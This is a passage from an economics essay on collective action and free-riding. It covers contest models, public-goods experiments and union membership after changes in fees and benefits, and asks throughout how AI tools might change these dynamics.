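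Whether the gap would be that wide depends on how much of each side's cost is human time that AI cannot replace. If that share is half for the federation, making everything else free only halves its total cost. A company with a share of a tenth can cut its cost to a tenth. If the company's share were a quarter, its cost could fall only to a quarter, and the two sides would be even.

The federation needs people to ask their neighbours for dues, meet in chapters to agree on a demand, and turn up at the hearing. The company needs executives to settle its strategy, lawyers who can appear in court, and people whom legislators know and trust. It also has to pay for mistakes, and one false statement by an AI agent in an official filing could be expensive. Human work probably makes up a larger share of the federation's costs, because the company does not have to persuade members to fund it, but how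 much larger is a guess.

Human effort may also count for more if legislators discount submissions that took no work. In the model, giving effort more weight has the same effect as making it easier to supply. If a unit of the federation's effort counted three times as much as a unit of the company's, the federation's chance of winning would rise from 29% to about 55%.

AI's largest effect could be on S, the stake on which people act. A lower cost of effort changes the odds by a factor of two or ten, while getting 20 regions to act as one multiplies them by 20. Suppose the regions free-ride on each other before AI arrives, which gives them a 9% chance of winning. If AI then gives the company the cost advantage above without helping the regions unite, their chance falls to 2%. If AI also makes agreements easy enough to negotiate and check that the regions act as one, their chance rises from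 9% to 29% despite the company's advantage. But software that can draft an agreement may not be able to hold the regions to it.

### Rising costs and the advantage of numbers

In the calculations so far, each unit of effort is as burdensome as the last. This is unrealistic for people who give their time. Most of them would barely notice giving ten minutes a year, but the tenth hour in a week means missing work or sleep.

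Using Tullock's rule for winning, Esteban and Ray (2001) showed in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* that a rising marginal cost of effort can reverse Olson's conclusion about large groups. If each person's marginal cost rises at least in proportion to their effort, larger groups are more likely to win even when the prize is a sum of money that the members must divide. For a pure collective good, such as a law, a much gentler rise is enough. Each member of the larger group still contributes less, but the group's total is larger because more people contribute the first units of effort, when marginal cost is lowest.

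Suppose a member's first bit of effort costs nothing and the marginal cost rises steadily, reaching $1 at the tenth unit, while the company still pays $1 for every unit. People who decide alone now have a 0.7% chance of winning instead of 0.0002%. With chapters that each act as one, the chance is 2.7%. A united federation has a 56% chance, which is lower than before because each member gives almost 16 units and the last ones cost over $1.50. Having many members helps in this version, but most of the difference in the chance of winning still comes from organization.

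This example puts the people at a greater disadvantage than Esteban and Ray's model does. In their model, each additional contribution is harder to make than the last, and equally so for everyone on every side. They argued that the difficulty should rise fastest for poor people, who can borrow little and tend to give time, of which "there are only 24 hours in the day". They expected large groups to form over issues such as job training or welfare, and small groups with narrow interests to fight with money over taxes and tariffs. A company that runs AI agents is an extreme case of fighting with money, because its thousandth agent costs about the same as its first, at least until the company runs short of computing power or of managers to check the work.

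AI assistants could push the people's side in the same direction. If members pay for an assistant instead of giving their own evenings to the work, effort costs them less, which helps them. But the cost of each additional unit of effort also rises less steeply, which reduces the advantage of having many members. Which effect is larger would depend on how much of the assistant's work members get free.

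Esteban and Ray also argued informally against the idea that small groups are more effective. Rulers have long followed the maxim "divide and conquer", which would be foolish if splitting an opponent into small groups made it stronger.

### Entry costs and several rivals

Entering a contest often involves costs such as a filing fee, an expert report or a lawyer's retainer. These costs deter the dispersed side most. A chapter acting alone against the company could expect a net gain of a small fraction of a cent, so any fee would keep it out. A region acting alone could expect about $41,000, so if taking part in the hearing costs $50,000, no region enters by itself and the company wins unopposed. The same fee would matter little to a united federation.

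Entry costs are also the clearest exception to the rule that equal savings change nothing. If AI cuts the cost of taking part from $50,000 to $5,000 for both sides, a region can afford to enter, and the people's chance of winning rises from zero to 9%. Each region would still prefer another to enter first. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (2025) examines how free-riding interacts with the decision to enter, but its model assumes that a group does only as well as its best member, which fits a legal objection better than a mass campaign.

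Suppose two companies oppose the law, and each would lose $50 million. If they decide separately, they free-ride on each other, and the united federation keeps its 67% chance. If they combine, W is $100 million and the federation's chance falls to 50%. Two managers can easily agree on a joint budget, so the federation should not count on the companies free-riding for long.

The companies might instead oppose each other, each valuing only its own version of the law. At equal costs, Corchón's formula gives the federation a 60% chance of winning and each company 20%. With the AI costs used earlier (half for the federation, a tenth for each company), however, the federation does best to spend nothing, although it would have a 29% chance against one such company. The two companies fighting each other would put in a total of 250 million units of effort. The federation's first unit would therefore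 add one chance in 250 million of winning $100 million, which is worth 40 cents, but that unit would cost 50 cents.

It could still get something, because one company's version may suit its members fairly well. Esteban and Ray deliberately left out the possibility of people free-riding on a neighbouring group. Muse's users were in roughly that position during Meta's dispute with Amazon.

### Contests decided by votes

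Elections differ from the Tullock model in two ways. The side with more votes wins outright, and neither side can turn out more voters than it has supporters. A company can pay for any number of agents to campaign, but the agents cannot vote.

In *Voter Turnout with Peer Punishment*, Levine and Mattozzi (2020) modelled two parties that get out the vote through social pressure. Each party sets a norm that members should vote unless it would be unusually hard for them, and members shame those who stay home without a good excuse. To get 300,000 votes, a party of a million needs only its keenest 30%, while a party of 400,000 needs 75%, including many people who find voting a real burden. But the larger party must then judge the excuses of 700,000 non-voters, compared with 100,000 for the smaller one. The larger party always has the advantage if excuses are easy to check, but if they are hard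 to check, it shames many people who had a good reason not to vote, and the smaller party may come out ahead.

Chapters should help a large federation identify free riders, since members who meet every week know who was ill and who chose not to contribute. However, the model is built on the assumption that shaming a neighbour has no downside for the person who does it, which is probably unrealistic.

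In this model, making voting easier can reduce turnout if it also makes voting harder to observe. Levine and Mattozzi cite research on postal voting in Switzerland that fits this prediction. An AI assistant that arranged a postal ballot would save its user a trip to the polling station, but neighbours would no longer see whether the user had voted.

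## Laboratory and field experiments on contributing to a group

Economists study free-riding with the public-goods game ("public good" is their usual name for a collective good). Each player gets some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put in a common pool. The experimenter increases the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including any who gave nothing.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) gave each of four players 20 tokens a round to keep or put into a shared pool. Every token in the pool paid 0.4 tokens to each player, so it was worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it. If players give either everything or nothing, they earn the following:

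| Players who give all 20 tokens | Each giver earns | Each free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A player earns 12 tokens more by keeping all 20 than by giving them, whatever the others do. Selfish players would therefore all give nothing and earn 20 each, although each would earn 32 if they all gave everything.

Real players start out much more generous than that. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 such experiments, in which people gave 40% to 60% of their money on average in the first rounds. But in the last round, 73% of the 1,042 players gave nothing. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, traced the decline to people who are willing to give if others do, but want to give slightly less than the others. When many people aim a little below the average, the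 average keeps falling. If an association gets a burst of donations in its first month, donations may follow the same pattern and fall to almost nothing, even if nobody changes their mind about the cause.

### Groups of 4 to 100

Olson expected large groups to do worse than small ones, partly because each member gets a smaller fraction of the gain. In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) compared groups of 4 and 10 to separate this effect from that of group size itself. The larger groups did worse when the giver's return shrank, but size alone made no significant difference.

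To test groups larger than ten, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students in groups of up to 100. When each token given to the group returned 30% of its value to every member, groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of 4 and 10. When it returned 75%, size made no clear difference. The comparison favours the large groups, though, because they had far more to gain from each token. At a 30% return, a token is worth a total of 1.2 tokens to a group of 4 and 30 tokens to a group of 100.

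Most of these students played for up to three extra points on their course grade, and each round lasted several days. The researchers counted anyone who missed a deadline as giving nothing. In the later rounds, 35% to 45% of the students in groups of 100 missed the deadline, which means those who did log on gave about half their tokens or more. Some of the missing students had probably decided to free-ride, but others may have forgotten. Reminders from an AI assistant could bring back those who forgot.

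Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, came closer to the conditions Olson had in mind by making the giver's own return very small. They linked four German laboratories by internet so that up to 100 students could play for cash at once. Each student received €1.20 in each of ten rounds. The whole project had 5,160 participants. The table shows the average share of their money that players gave in the treatments that tested Olson's prediction, with eight groups in each treatment.

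| Group size | Return to each member from €1 | First round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 cents | 42% | 13% | 27% |
| 60 | 2 cents | 26% | 3% | 11% |
| 60 | 4 cents | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| 100 | 2 cents | 32% | 4% | 13% |
| 100 | 4 cents | 39% | 8% | 23% |

Groups of 100 with a 4-cent return did about as well as groups of 8 with a 25-cent return, so Weimann and colleagues concluded that Olson was wrong. This seems right for the first few rounds, but by the tenth, almost everyone in the large groups was keeping almost everything. The later rounds matter for an association because it has to collect dues every year.

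A return of 2 cents on the dollar is also much higher than members of a very large group can expect. In the earlier example, a law was worth $100 to each of a million people and the campaign for it cost $10 million. Each dollar given returned a thousandth of a cent to the giver, which is 2,000 times less. For a dollar to return 2 cents, the campaign would have to cost only $5,000.

The most useful result for the question about AI is that people gave much more when their return improved slightly. In groups of 100, doubling the return from 2 to 4 cents per euro raised giving from 13% to 23%, although a selfish player would give nothing at either rate. Cheaper campaigns might therefore attract more money well before contributing becomes worthwhile for any one person.

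How far this extends depends on what the players were reacting to. The total benefit to the group doesn't fully explain their giving, because the groups of 8 gave twice as much as the groups of 100 with a 2-cent return, although a euro was worth €2 in total to both. So a million people may not give much towards the law, even though each dollar spent on it brings them $10 between them. Weimann and colleagues think people give more when the benefit of cooperating is more obvious, which they measure by how far the return to each member exceeds the break-even point of one divided by the number of members. On that measure the law scores close to zero, even if AI makes the campaign ten times cheaper. Experiments with 100 people can't show whether this measure predicts giving in a group of a million.

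Turnover among members may matter as well as their number. Otten, Frey and colleagues (2022), in *Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game*, analysed about 1.5 million decisions by 135,000 players of an online game. Groups cooperated less when their membership changed, apparently in part because newcomers gave less until they had settled in. The researchers did not control who moved, so unhappy groups may also have lost more members. Still, if AI makes associations effortless to join and leave, the resulting turnover could reduce cooperation.

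### Punishing free-riders

Fehr and Gächter also tested a selective incentive. In half of the rounds, players saw what each of the others had given and could then pay to reduce any other player's income. The first punishment point against someone cost the punisher one token and took away 10% of the target's income for the round. In the worked example, a free-rider among three givers earns 44 tokens. If each giver spends one token on a punishment point, the free-rider is left with 30.8, which is less than the 32 from giving. But each giver would prefer that somebody else paid for the punishment, so selfish players would never punish anyone.

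The 112 students punished free-riders heavily anyway. In groups that stayed together, players gave an average of 17.0 of their 20 tokens when punishment was possible and 7.5 when it was not. In the final round, the averages were 18.2 and 3.2. When the researchers reshuffled the groups every round, so that punishing someone could bring no later benefit, the averages were 11.5 with punishment and 3.7 without. Punishment roughly tripled contributions among strangers, but only the stable groups came close to full cooperation, which gives some support for chapters whose members keep meeting.

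The setting suited punishment because each person had only three others to watch, the computer displayed exactly what each had given, and nobody could find out who had punished them. A chapter treasurer who scolds a neighbour is not anonymous. Still, people do punish free-riders outside the laboratory. Fehr and Gächter mention the British miners' strike of 1984, when mining communities expelled strike-breakers from football teams and choirs.

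In a larger group, members often cannot see who contributed. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* reports an experiment in which players knew the group's total but had only unreliable information about individuals. Players could commit themselves to a penalty on the group if cooperation fell short of a target. This produced more cooperation than either no punishment or punishment of individuals. It resembles the earlier idea of a federation that gives a chapter its training only if 45 of the 50 members have paid, except that a federation's centre would impose the penalty, while the players accepted it themselves.

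Individual punishment may be harder to use in a federation than in a single group. *Cooperation, punishment, and group change in multilevel public goods experiments* placed two local groups inside a larger one. Punishment worked less well there than in a single group, and only after players had gained experience in a single group. One possible reason is that players disagree about whether giving generously to the local group and nothing to the larger one counts as free-riding.

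### Voting to reward contributors

Members can also reward people who contribute. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026) recruited people online into 76 groups of five, which played for 25 rounds. In each round, each player received 10 units and chose how many to contribute to a pool, which the researchers doubled. Players could vote on who would share in the pool, and the researchers varied how much it cost to vote.

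In 18 groups, everyone then got an equal share of the pool. In the others, players could vote to give the pool to those who had contributed at least the group average, to those who had contributed the average or less, or to everyone equally. They could also abstain. If a majority chose the first option, the pool became a selective incentive, because anyone who had contributed less than the average got nothing from it.

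| | Equal shares, no vote | Free vote | Vote costs 1 unit | Vote costs 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 18 | 18 | 21 | 19 |
| Average contribution (out of 10) | 3.9 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Players who abstained | – | 2.4% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| Average payout after voting costs | 7.8 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 8.5 |

All three kinds of voting group contributed more than the groups without a vote. Contributions rose over time when voting was free, stayed roughly level when it was not, and fell in the groups without a vote. The benefit of a free vote varied, since some groups settled on rewarding contributors and others rewarded them much less.

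Charging one unit to vote raised abstention from 2% to 27%, but the average contribution fell by only about half a unit, which is too little to distinguish from chance with so few groups. Charging three units did more harm, though those groups still contributed more than the groups without a vote. Voting costs used up most of the benefit, and the remaining advantage in payouts could also be due to chance.

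When voting carried a charge, fewer people voted, and those who kept voting favoured contributors about as often as before. Salahshour and colleagues had thought a modest charge might help by discouraging people who used their votes to reward low contributors, but they found no sign of this. Abstaining became a new way to free-ride. In rounds where some players voted and others abstained, abstainers' payouts were 3.5 units lower than voters' when voting was free, about the same when it cost one unit, and 1.8 units higher when it cost three. Players who saw abstention pay off were more likely to abstain in the next round.

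AI tools that make taking part easier may raise turnout most by removing the last bit of effort. In the experiment, abstention was 13 percentage points lower when the charge was one unit instead of three, and another 24 points lower when there was no charge. An assistant that shortens a union ballot from an hour to ten minutes might therefore raise turnout less than one that shortens it from ten minutes to a few seconds. This comparison is rough at best, because the charge was in money, and real voters also have to read the proposals and decide how to vote. If the assistant does that for them too, the experiment no longer applies, since its players all chose for themselves.

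The small size of the groups is a bigger limitation. One vote among five often decides the result, so a player who abstains from a free vote may end up worse off. In a union of a million, one vote practically never decides anything, and members can free-ride on each other's attention even when voting is free. The result therefore applies better to a chapter vote than to a national ballot. Salahshour and colleagues also point out that they did not test voting by itself. They compared voted rewards with equal shares, and the rewards may explain most of the effect.

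When voting cost three units, players overstated their participation, reporting more votes for contributors and fewer abstentions than the computer had recorded. An association that wants to know whether a new tool has made its members more active should check its records as well as asking them.

### Dividing money between a chapter and the centre

Some experiments imitate a federation by adding a second pool, which benefits several small groups at once.

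Fellner and Lünser (2008), in *Cooperation in Local and Global Groups*, assigned 128 students in Bonn to groups of eight, each made up of two local groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, a player divided 20 points between a private account, a local pool and a wider pool. Players could see what each member of their local group had given to the local pool, and the screen highlighted whoever had given the most. For the wider pool, they saw only totals and averages.

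When a point produced 1.6 points in total in either pool, players gave an average of 10.9 points to the local pool and 1.4 to the wider one. This could reflect loyalty, but a point in the local pool also returned twice as much to the giver. When the researchers raised the total value of a point in the wider pool to 2.4, players at first gave more to it than to the local pool. But their contributions to it soon fell, while those to the local pool held steady. Over all 20 rounds, they averaged 5.7 points to the wider pool and 4.6 to the local one. Their combined contributions were about two points lower than when the pools were equally valuable, perhaps because players had trouble settling on one pool.

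In *Leveling up?*, Gallier, Goeschl and colleagues (2019) used the same design with 616 residents of four neighbourhoods in Heidelberg and Mannheim. Each had €8 to divide. A euro in the local pool returned 50 cents to each of four people, and a euro in the regional pool returned either 25 or 50 cents to each of eight. The researchers told half of the participants that the other three people in their local group were neighbours.

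Among people who did not know this, raising the regional return to 50 cents increased regional giving from €2.88 to €4.64. Among those who did, giving rose by a statistically similar amount, from €2.82 to €4.42. Residents who felt strongly attached to their neighbourhood gave more to the local pool when they knew that it helped their neighbours, but they also moved money to the regional pool when its return improved. The study was too small to rule out a moderate local bias. Participants also did not see what others had given, so there were no later rounds in which regional giving might have collapsed as it did in Bonn.

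In Gallier and colleagues' experiment, most of the extra money given to the regional pool came out of the local pool, and the amount people kept for themselves hardly changed. Blackwell and McKee (2003), in *Only for my own neighborhood?*, had found instead that players reduced their private accounts to support the wider pool. However, Fellner and Lünser object that this result rests on a single independent observation for each version of the game. In later experiments in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan, Blackwell and McKee (2010), in *Is There a Bias Toward Contributing to Local Public Goods?*, found that participants in all three countries gave significantly more to the small group's pool than to the wider one.

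Local loyalty seems to reduce contributions to the wider pool when both pools compete for the same money and the local one offers a better return or more recognition. It does much less harm, at least at first, when the wider pool clearly achieves more. Loyalty could increase contributions to the wider pool if chapters pressed their own members for the centre's share, as Olson suggested, but none of these experiments tested that. In Bonn, for example, players could not see who in their local group had given to the wider pool. A federation that uses AI to send each member a personal appeal from the centre would have the same weakness. Software that shows a chapter its own members' payments to the centre might avoid it.

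### Activists who expect others to do the work

In the games, people tend to give more when others give more, but two field experiments on political activists found the reverse. Davide Cantoni and colleagues, in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), asked university students in Hong Kong whether they planned to join an upcoming anti-authoritarian march and how many others they expected to go. The day before the march, the researchers told a random subset of them how many of their fellow students planned to attend. After learning this, students who had underestimated the number became less likely to march, and those who had overestimated it became more likely.

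Anselm Hager and colleagues (2021), in *Political Activists as Free-Riders*, worked with a large European party during a national election. They gave some canvassers true information about how much their peers intended to canvass, then measured canvassing with data from the party's smartphone app. Those who learned that their peers planned to canvass more than expected canvassed less themselves. The effect was larger among supporters with weaker social ties to the party, which again suggests that chapters can help.

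The results may differ from those in the laboratory because, in the standard game, a token is worth the same to the group however much the others give. A march that already has 100,000 people gains little from one more, so someone who cares only about the result has less reason to go. Campaigns often publicize large numbers to encourage people, and AI could keep such counts up to date for every street. These experiments suggest that doing so might discourage people who had expected less support. Both studies covered effort over a few days or weeks by students or people already active in a party, so they provide little evidence on whether someone will join an association and keep paying dues.

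### AI models as players

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University had OpenAI models play the public-goods game, with 100 points to contribute or keep. GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first, contributed 96% of the time, while o1, which reasons before it answers, contributed 20% of the time.

Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. A model playing for points also pays no dues and faces no neighbours. But the result points to a risk for associations. When a member asks an assistant whether their subscription is worth the money, the assistant might count only the benefit to that member and leave out the benefit to everyone else. Researchers could test how much this matters by giving real members assistants that present the choice in different ways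 and seeing who renews.

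## Natural experiments: what happened when union fees and benefits changed

Changes in union fees and benefits are a good test of Olson's theory because the pay scale a union negotiates usually applies to everyone in the job. Under American law, non-members who work under a union contract get the same pay, benefits and grievance procedure as members. Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2022), in *Right-to-Work Laws, Unionization, and Wage Setting*, found that workers under union contracts earn about 16% more than similar workers without one. Some of that gap may exist because unions organize in well-paid jobs. But non-members also get whatever part the union won, so a self-interested person needs another reason to join.

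Most people who can have union representation without joining the union still join. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) estimates that 16.5 million American employees had union representation in 2025, and that 14.7 million of them were members. Many of those in private companies would have had to pay the union something even if they hadn't joined. But no government employee has had to pay since 2018, and 7.3 million still belonged to a union in 2025. Even if all 1.8 million represented non-members worked for the government, four in five government employees with union representation would be members. This fits Olson's theory only if members get something that non-members don't, even if it is just their colleagues' approval.

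Union density, the share of employees who belong to a union, is low in the United States because few workplaces have a union at all. It was 10.0% in 2025, half of the 20.1% recorded in 1983. Among government employees it was 32.9%, and in private companies 5.9%. (The Bureau collected no data in October 2025 because of a government shutdown, so small changes from 2024 mean little.)

### Right-to-work laws

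In 24 American states, a private-sector worker who declines to join the union may still have to pay it for negotiating the contract. The other 26 have right-to-work laws, which remove that obligation. In 1947, Congress allowed states to pass such laws, and several, mostly in the South, did so almost at once.

Unions are about twice as common in states without right-to-work laws. In education and public administration, they represent around half of employees in those states and less than a quarter in right-to-work states. But people in the South may have been less supportive of unions to begin with, in which case the laws would be partly a result of weak unions.

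Fortin and colleagues avoided this problem by studying five states that adopted right-to-work rules between 2011 and 2017: Wisconsin, Indiana, Michigan, West Virginia and Kentucky. They compared changes in union coverage there with changes in states that never had such a law. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. Coverage in the adopting states then fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to the others in the first year, and by 4.0 points after five years. The average fall over the whole period was nearly two points, or about one and a half when the comparison included only neighbouring industrial states.

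Much of this effect came from Wisconsin's public employees. In 2011 the state's Act 10 made dues voluntary for most of them, but it also restricted what their unions could bargain over and required each union to win an annual vote to keep its status. Across the five states, coverage fell by about six points in the public sector and by less than one in the private sector. Without Wisconsin's public employees, the estimates are much smaller and often indistinguishable from zero. Fortin and colleagues therefore regard their main result as an upper bound on the effect of voluntary dues alone.

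The result could be too low because it measures coverage, and employees who stop paying but stay under the contract still count as covered. Olson would expect this free riding to be the first effect, but the estimates leave it out. They capture a later effect, in which unions with less money organize fewer workplaces and lose some of those they had.

That later effect may take decades to appear in full. Fortin and colleagues cite an older study of union elections by David Ellwood and Glenn Fine, which estimated the long-run loss from laws passed between 1951 and 1977 at 5 to 10 points. But a more recent re-examination found no significant effect.

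Wages also fell, by a little over 1%. If the laws had affected pay only by reducing the number of people under union contracts, wages should have fallen by about 0.3% (a two-point drop in coverage times a 16% wage gap). Fortin and colleagues suggest that non-union employers had been paying more to keep unions out, and could stop once unions became less of a threat. If they are right, a union's collective good also benefits people at other companies, whom it could never ask for dues. But the wage estimates are imprecise, and five states are too few to settle the question.

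Michigan's legislature voted in March 2023 to repeal its right-to-work law, which may show whether compulsory fees help unions recover what they lost when fees were voluntary. The repeal applies only to private employers. In *I Was Never a Member of a Teachers Union Until Now* (Ravitch, 2023), a Michigan professor explains that it could not help teachers and other public employees because the Supreme Court had already barred compulsory fees for them.

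### The Janus ruling

The court decided the case, *Janus v. AFSCME*, in June 2018. Mark Janus worked on child-support cases for the state of Illinois and did not want to support the union that negotiated his contract, the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME). He had to pay the union about $45 a month, 78% of full dues. The court held that such compulsory fees violated the free-speech rights of public employees nationwide.

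The ruling greatly raised the price of being a member compared with not being one. In Janus's workplace, full dues were about $57 a month. Before the ruling, nonmembers had to pay $45, so joining cost only about $12 more. Afterwards, nonmembers paid nothing, so joining cost the full $57.

People who had paid only because it was compulsory disappeared from the unions' books almost immediately. AFSCME's annual reports to the Department of Labor listed about 112,000 fee-payers in 2017 and about 2,200 in 2018. At the Service Employees International Union, the number fell from about 105,000 to under 6,000.

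Most public-sector union members stayed after the Janus ruling. The share of public-sector workers in unions fell from 34.4% in 2017, the last full year before the ruling, to 32.9% in 2025, but the number of members was slightly higher. Smith (2026), writing for a think tank that opposes compulsory fees, emphasizes in *Illinois at near record-low union membership in 2025* that thousands of government workers in Janus's home state have rejected membership. But Illinois has hundreds of thousands of government workers, so the loss could still be small.

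Inertia probably explains part of the difference between the fee-payers and the members, because the ruling treated the two groups differently. Employers stopped deducting fees from non-members automatically, and a non-member who wanted to keep paying had to sign up. A member who wanted to stop had to resign, and some contracts and state laws allowed this only during a few weeks each year. The difference is therefore not enough to conclude that people cared little about the price.

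The unions had also expected the ruling. AFSCME's organizers spoke individually with hundreds of thousands of members beforehand and asked them to recommit. California and New Jersey gave unions better access to newly hired employees and their contact details. New York changed its law in 2018 so that public-sector unions no longer had to represent non-members in some disciplinary cases, which turned a service everyone had received into a selective incentive. The national figures don't show how many members the unions would have lost if they and their allies had done nothing. The episode is better evidence about well-prepared unions with friendly state governments than about voluntary dues in general.

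### Unemployment insurance through the union

Several European countries went much further than New York in tying a benefit to membership. In the Ghent system, named after the Belgian city, unions run government-subsidized unemployment insurance funds. Eurofound's *Independent unemployment insurance fund 'undermining unions'* (2005), an article from the EU's agency for research on working conditions, describes the Finnish version. Everyone in Finland can claim a basic allowance, but only fund members can claim a much higher benefit linked to their former earnings. Workers could in theory join a union's fund without joining the union, but in practice they joined both. In surveys, Finns named the benefit as one of their main reasons for belonging to a union.

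Union density in the Ghent countries has been among the highest in the world. In 2000 it was about 80% in Sweden, compared with just over 50% in neighbouring Norway, where the state provides unemployment insurance. The two countries also differ in their industries and political history, so insurance probably doesn't explain the whole gap of nearly 30 points.

A change within Sweden gives a cleaner comparison. A centre-right government that took office in late 2006 raised insurance fund fees from January 2007, roughly tripling many of them, and ended tax relief on both the fees and union dues. In 2008 it tied each fund's fee to the unemployment rate among its members, so insurance cost most in the occupations where people were most likely to need it. Union density fell from 77% in 2006 to 71% in 2008, a very large drop for two years.

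When insurance fees rose sharply, many Swedes may have saved money by leaving their union and keeping the insurance, which did not require union membership. Others gave up both. Union dues became more expensive at the same time because they lost their tax relief, so the six-point fall was a response to both price increases.

The government returned the fees to roughly their old level in 2014, but density did not recover and has stayed at around 70%. Either people who leave a union get used to being outside it, or other causes were keeping density down by then.

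### A Finnish fund without a union

In 1992 a new Finnish fund called YTK began offering workers the same earnings-related unemployment insurance without requiring them to join a union, for considerably less than a union's membership fee. At first it accepted only private-sector workers, but it later opened to everyone.

YTK is the clearest real case of undercutting, the weakness that Stigler identified in Olson's account of member benefits. The law sets the unemployment benefit, so YTK's insurance was practically identical to a union's. YTK could charge less because it did not negotiate wages, keep a strike fund or support workplace representatives. The difference between its price and a union's was roughly what the union charged for everything else it did. Finnish unions tend to charge a percentage of pay, while YTK charges a flat fee, which may be why its early members earned well above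 the average.

The table, from Eurofound, gives membership of YTK and the three Finnish union confederations as a percentage of the labour force.

| Year | YTK | SAK (mostly manual workers) | STTK (salaried employees) | Akava (graduates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1.5 | 45.9 | 25.0 | 12.9 |
| 1996 | 3.4 | 44.6 | 25.5 | 13.6 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 41.4 | 24.1 | 15.1 |
| 2003 | 8.6 | 40.4 | 24.6 | 16.8 |

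YTK grew every year, in booms and slumps. Its membership reached 10% of the labour force in October 2005 and nearly half a million by 2020.

How much the unions lost is less certain, because estimates differ. The three confederations' combined share of the labour force fell only from about 84% to 82% over the decade in the table. In the Finnish labour ministry's survey, union density among employees was 85% in 1993, 79% in 2000 and 83% in 2001. The economists Petri Böckerman and Roope Uusitalo used data on individual workers and found a much steeper fall, of more than ten percentage points in less than ten years. They estimated that changes in the workforce and the labour market explained about a quarter of this fall, and concluded that YTK was the main reason for the rest.

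That would make YTK responsible for about seven or eight points, which is plausible but near the maximum. YTK had 9% of the labour force in 2004, so it could have lowered union membership by about nine points only if all its members would otherwise have joined a union. About half of those who joined in the 1990s came directly from unions, but many of the others were young people in private services, where unions were weak anyway. The estimate is also based on what remained after Böckerman and Uusitalo accounted for other causes, so it may include a change in attitudes that would have happened without YTK.

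YTK grew slowly. It sold equivalent unemployment insurance at a lower price for twelve years, and many employers encouraged their staff to buy it, but it gained only about 0.7% of the labour force a year. Most union members kept paying the higher price. Some undoubtedly wanted the union's other services or supported its aims, and some had probably never compared the two. Unions could also win people back. ERTO, a union for clerical and service employees, began recruiting aggressively in 2002 and had gained about 10,000 members by spring 2005, a third of them from YTK.

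Sweden also got an independent fund in 1998, and Denmark allowed funds to compete across occupations in 2002. An association that relies on a standard service any competent rival could supply should probably expect the same slow decline in membership, especially among people new to the workforce who have never been members.

### Cheaper dues in Norway

Norway, where unions did not have the insurance funds, lets members deduct union dues from their taxable income up to a limit. The government raised that limit from 900 kroner in 2001 to 3,750 in 2012. At a tax rate of 28%, a member's maximum saving rose from about 250 kroner a year to 1,050. *Do Public Subsidies of Union Membership Increase Union Membership Rates?* (Barth, Bryson and Dale-Olsen, 2020) uses tax records to estimate how private-sector workers responded.

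The average fee also rose over the period, from 3,430 kroner to 4,980, so the price after tax went up from 3,180 to 3,930. Without the higher limit it would have been 4,730, so the government in effect cut the price of membership by 800 kroner a year, or about $140.

Everyone who claimed the full deduction saved the same sum in a given year, so comparing one year with another would mix up the effect of the tax change with everything else that happened in Norway. Barth and colleagues instead compared workers facing different union fees, because a saving of 1,050 kroner is a bigger share of a low fee than of a high one. They averaged the fees that members paid in each combination of industry and occupation, assigned that average to non-members in the same kind of job, and followed people who stayed with the same employer. More people joined or stayed in a union where the saving was a larger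 share of the fee.

An extra 100 kroner of tax relief raised the probability of membership by about 0.7 percentage points. Private-sector union density hardly changed over the whole period, staying a little over 40%, but Barth and colleagues calculated that it would have fallen by almost 5 points if the tax rules had stayed as they were in 2001. (Their introduction gives 2 points, but a revised version of the study, *Turning Non-members into Members* (Barth, Bryson and Dale-Olsen, 2022), keeps the figure of 5 and puts the loss among temporary workers at 10.) The estimate is less secure than the amount of data suggests, because the effect halves when the calculation allows for individual trends among workers, and it is absent in construction.

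If AI cut a union's running costs and the union passed the saving on to members, its membership might grow only a little. In the same data, a 10% rise in the fee, or about 500 kroner in 2012, reduced membership by only 0.7 points, so a 10% cut might add about as much. Oddly, just 100 kroner of tax relief had an effect of the same size. One reason may be that a higher fee buys members something, such as a bigger strike fund, and they would lose some of it if the fee fell. A union that lowered its fee without reducing its services might therefore gain more than 0.7 points, though the gain would still be modest.

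### Legal cover for teachers

British teaching unions offer legal insurance that nobody has managed to undercut. Teachers in public-sector schools get nationally set pay and conditions whether or not they join a union, and since 1990 it has been unlawful for employers to require membership. Yet the share of teachers in a union rose from 76.5% in 1993 to a peak of 87% in 2005, while the share in the rest of the workforce fell by six percentage points. *Why Unions Survive* (Murphy 2019) argues that teachers were joining for the legal insurance.

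A pupil's accusation of assault can end a teacher's career. The unions provide a representative at the school's internal hearing and a lawyer if the case goes further, but only to teachers who were members both at the time of the alleged incident and when the accusation was made. This rule stops teachers from waiting until they are in trouble to join. Murphy estimated from local authorities' records that, over a 35-year career, a teacher has about a 24% chance of facing at least one accusation that is not upheld, or 0.7% in any year. Dues in the two largest unions were about £170 a year. On those figures, the cover would pay for itself if it saved a wrongly accused teacher about £25,000 on average, which seems plausible when the alternative may be losing a profession.

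Murphy tested whether fear of accusations made teachers join unions by counting newspaper stories about accused teachers in each region of the UK from 1992 to 2010. Five additional stories in a region raised the probability that a teacher there was a union member the following year by 2.2 percentage points. Men responded to stories about male teachers but not to those about women, and secondary-school teachers responded to stories about secondary schools but not primary ones. We would expect this pattern if teachers were weighing their own risk of being accused. It would not appear if bad publicity had simply made teachers feel embattled and draw together, and it is also hard to explain by unions recruiting harder in the same regions.

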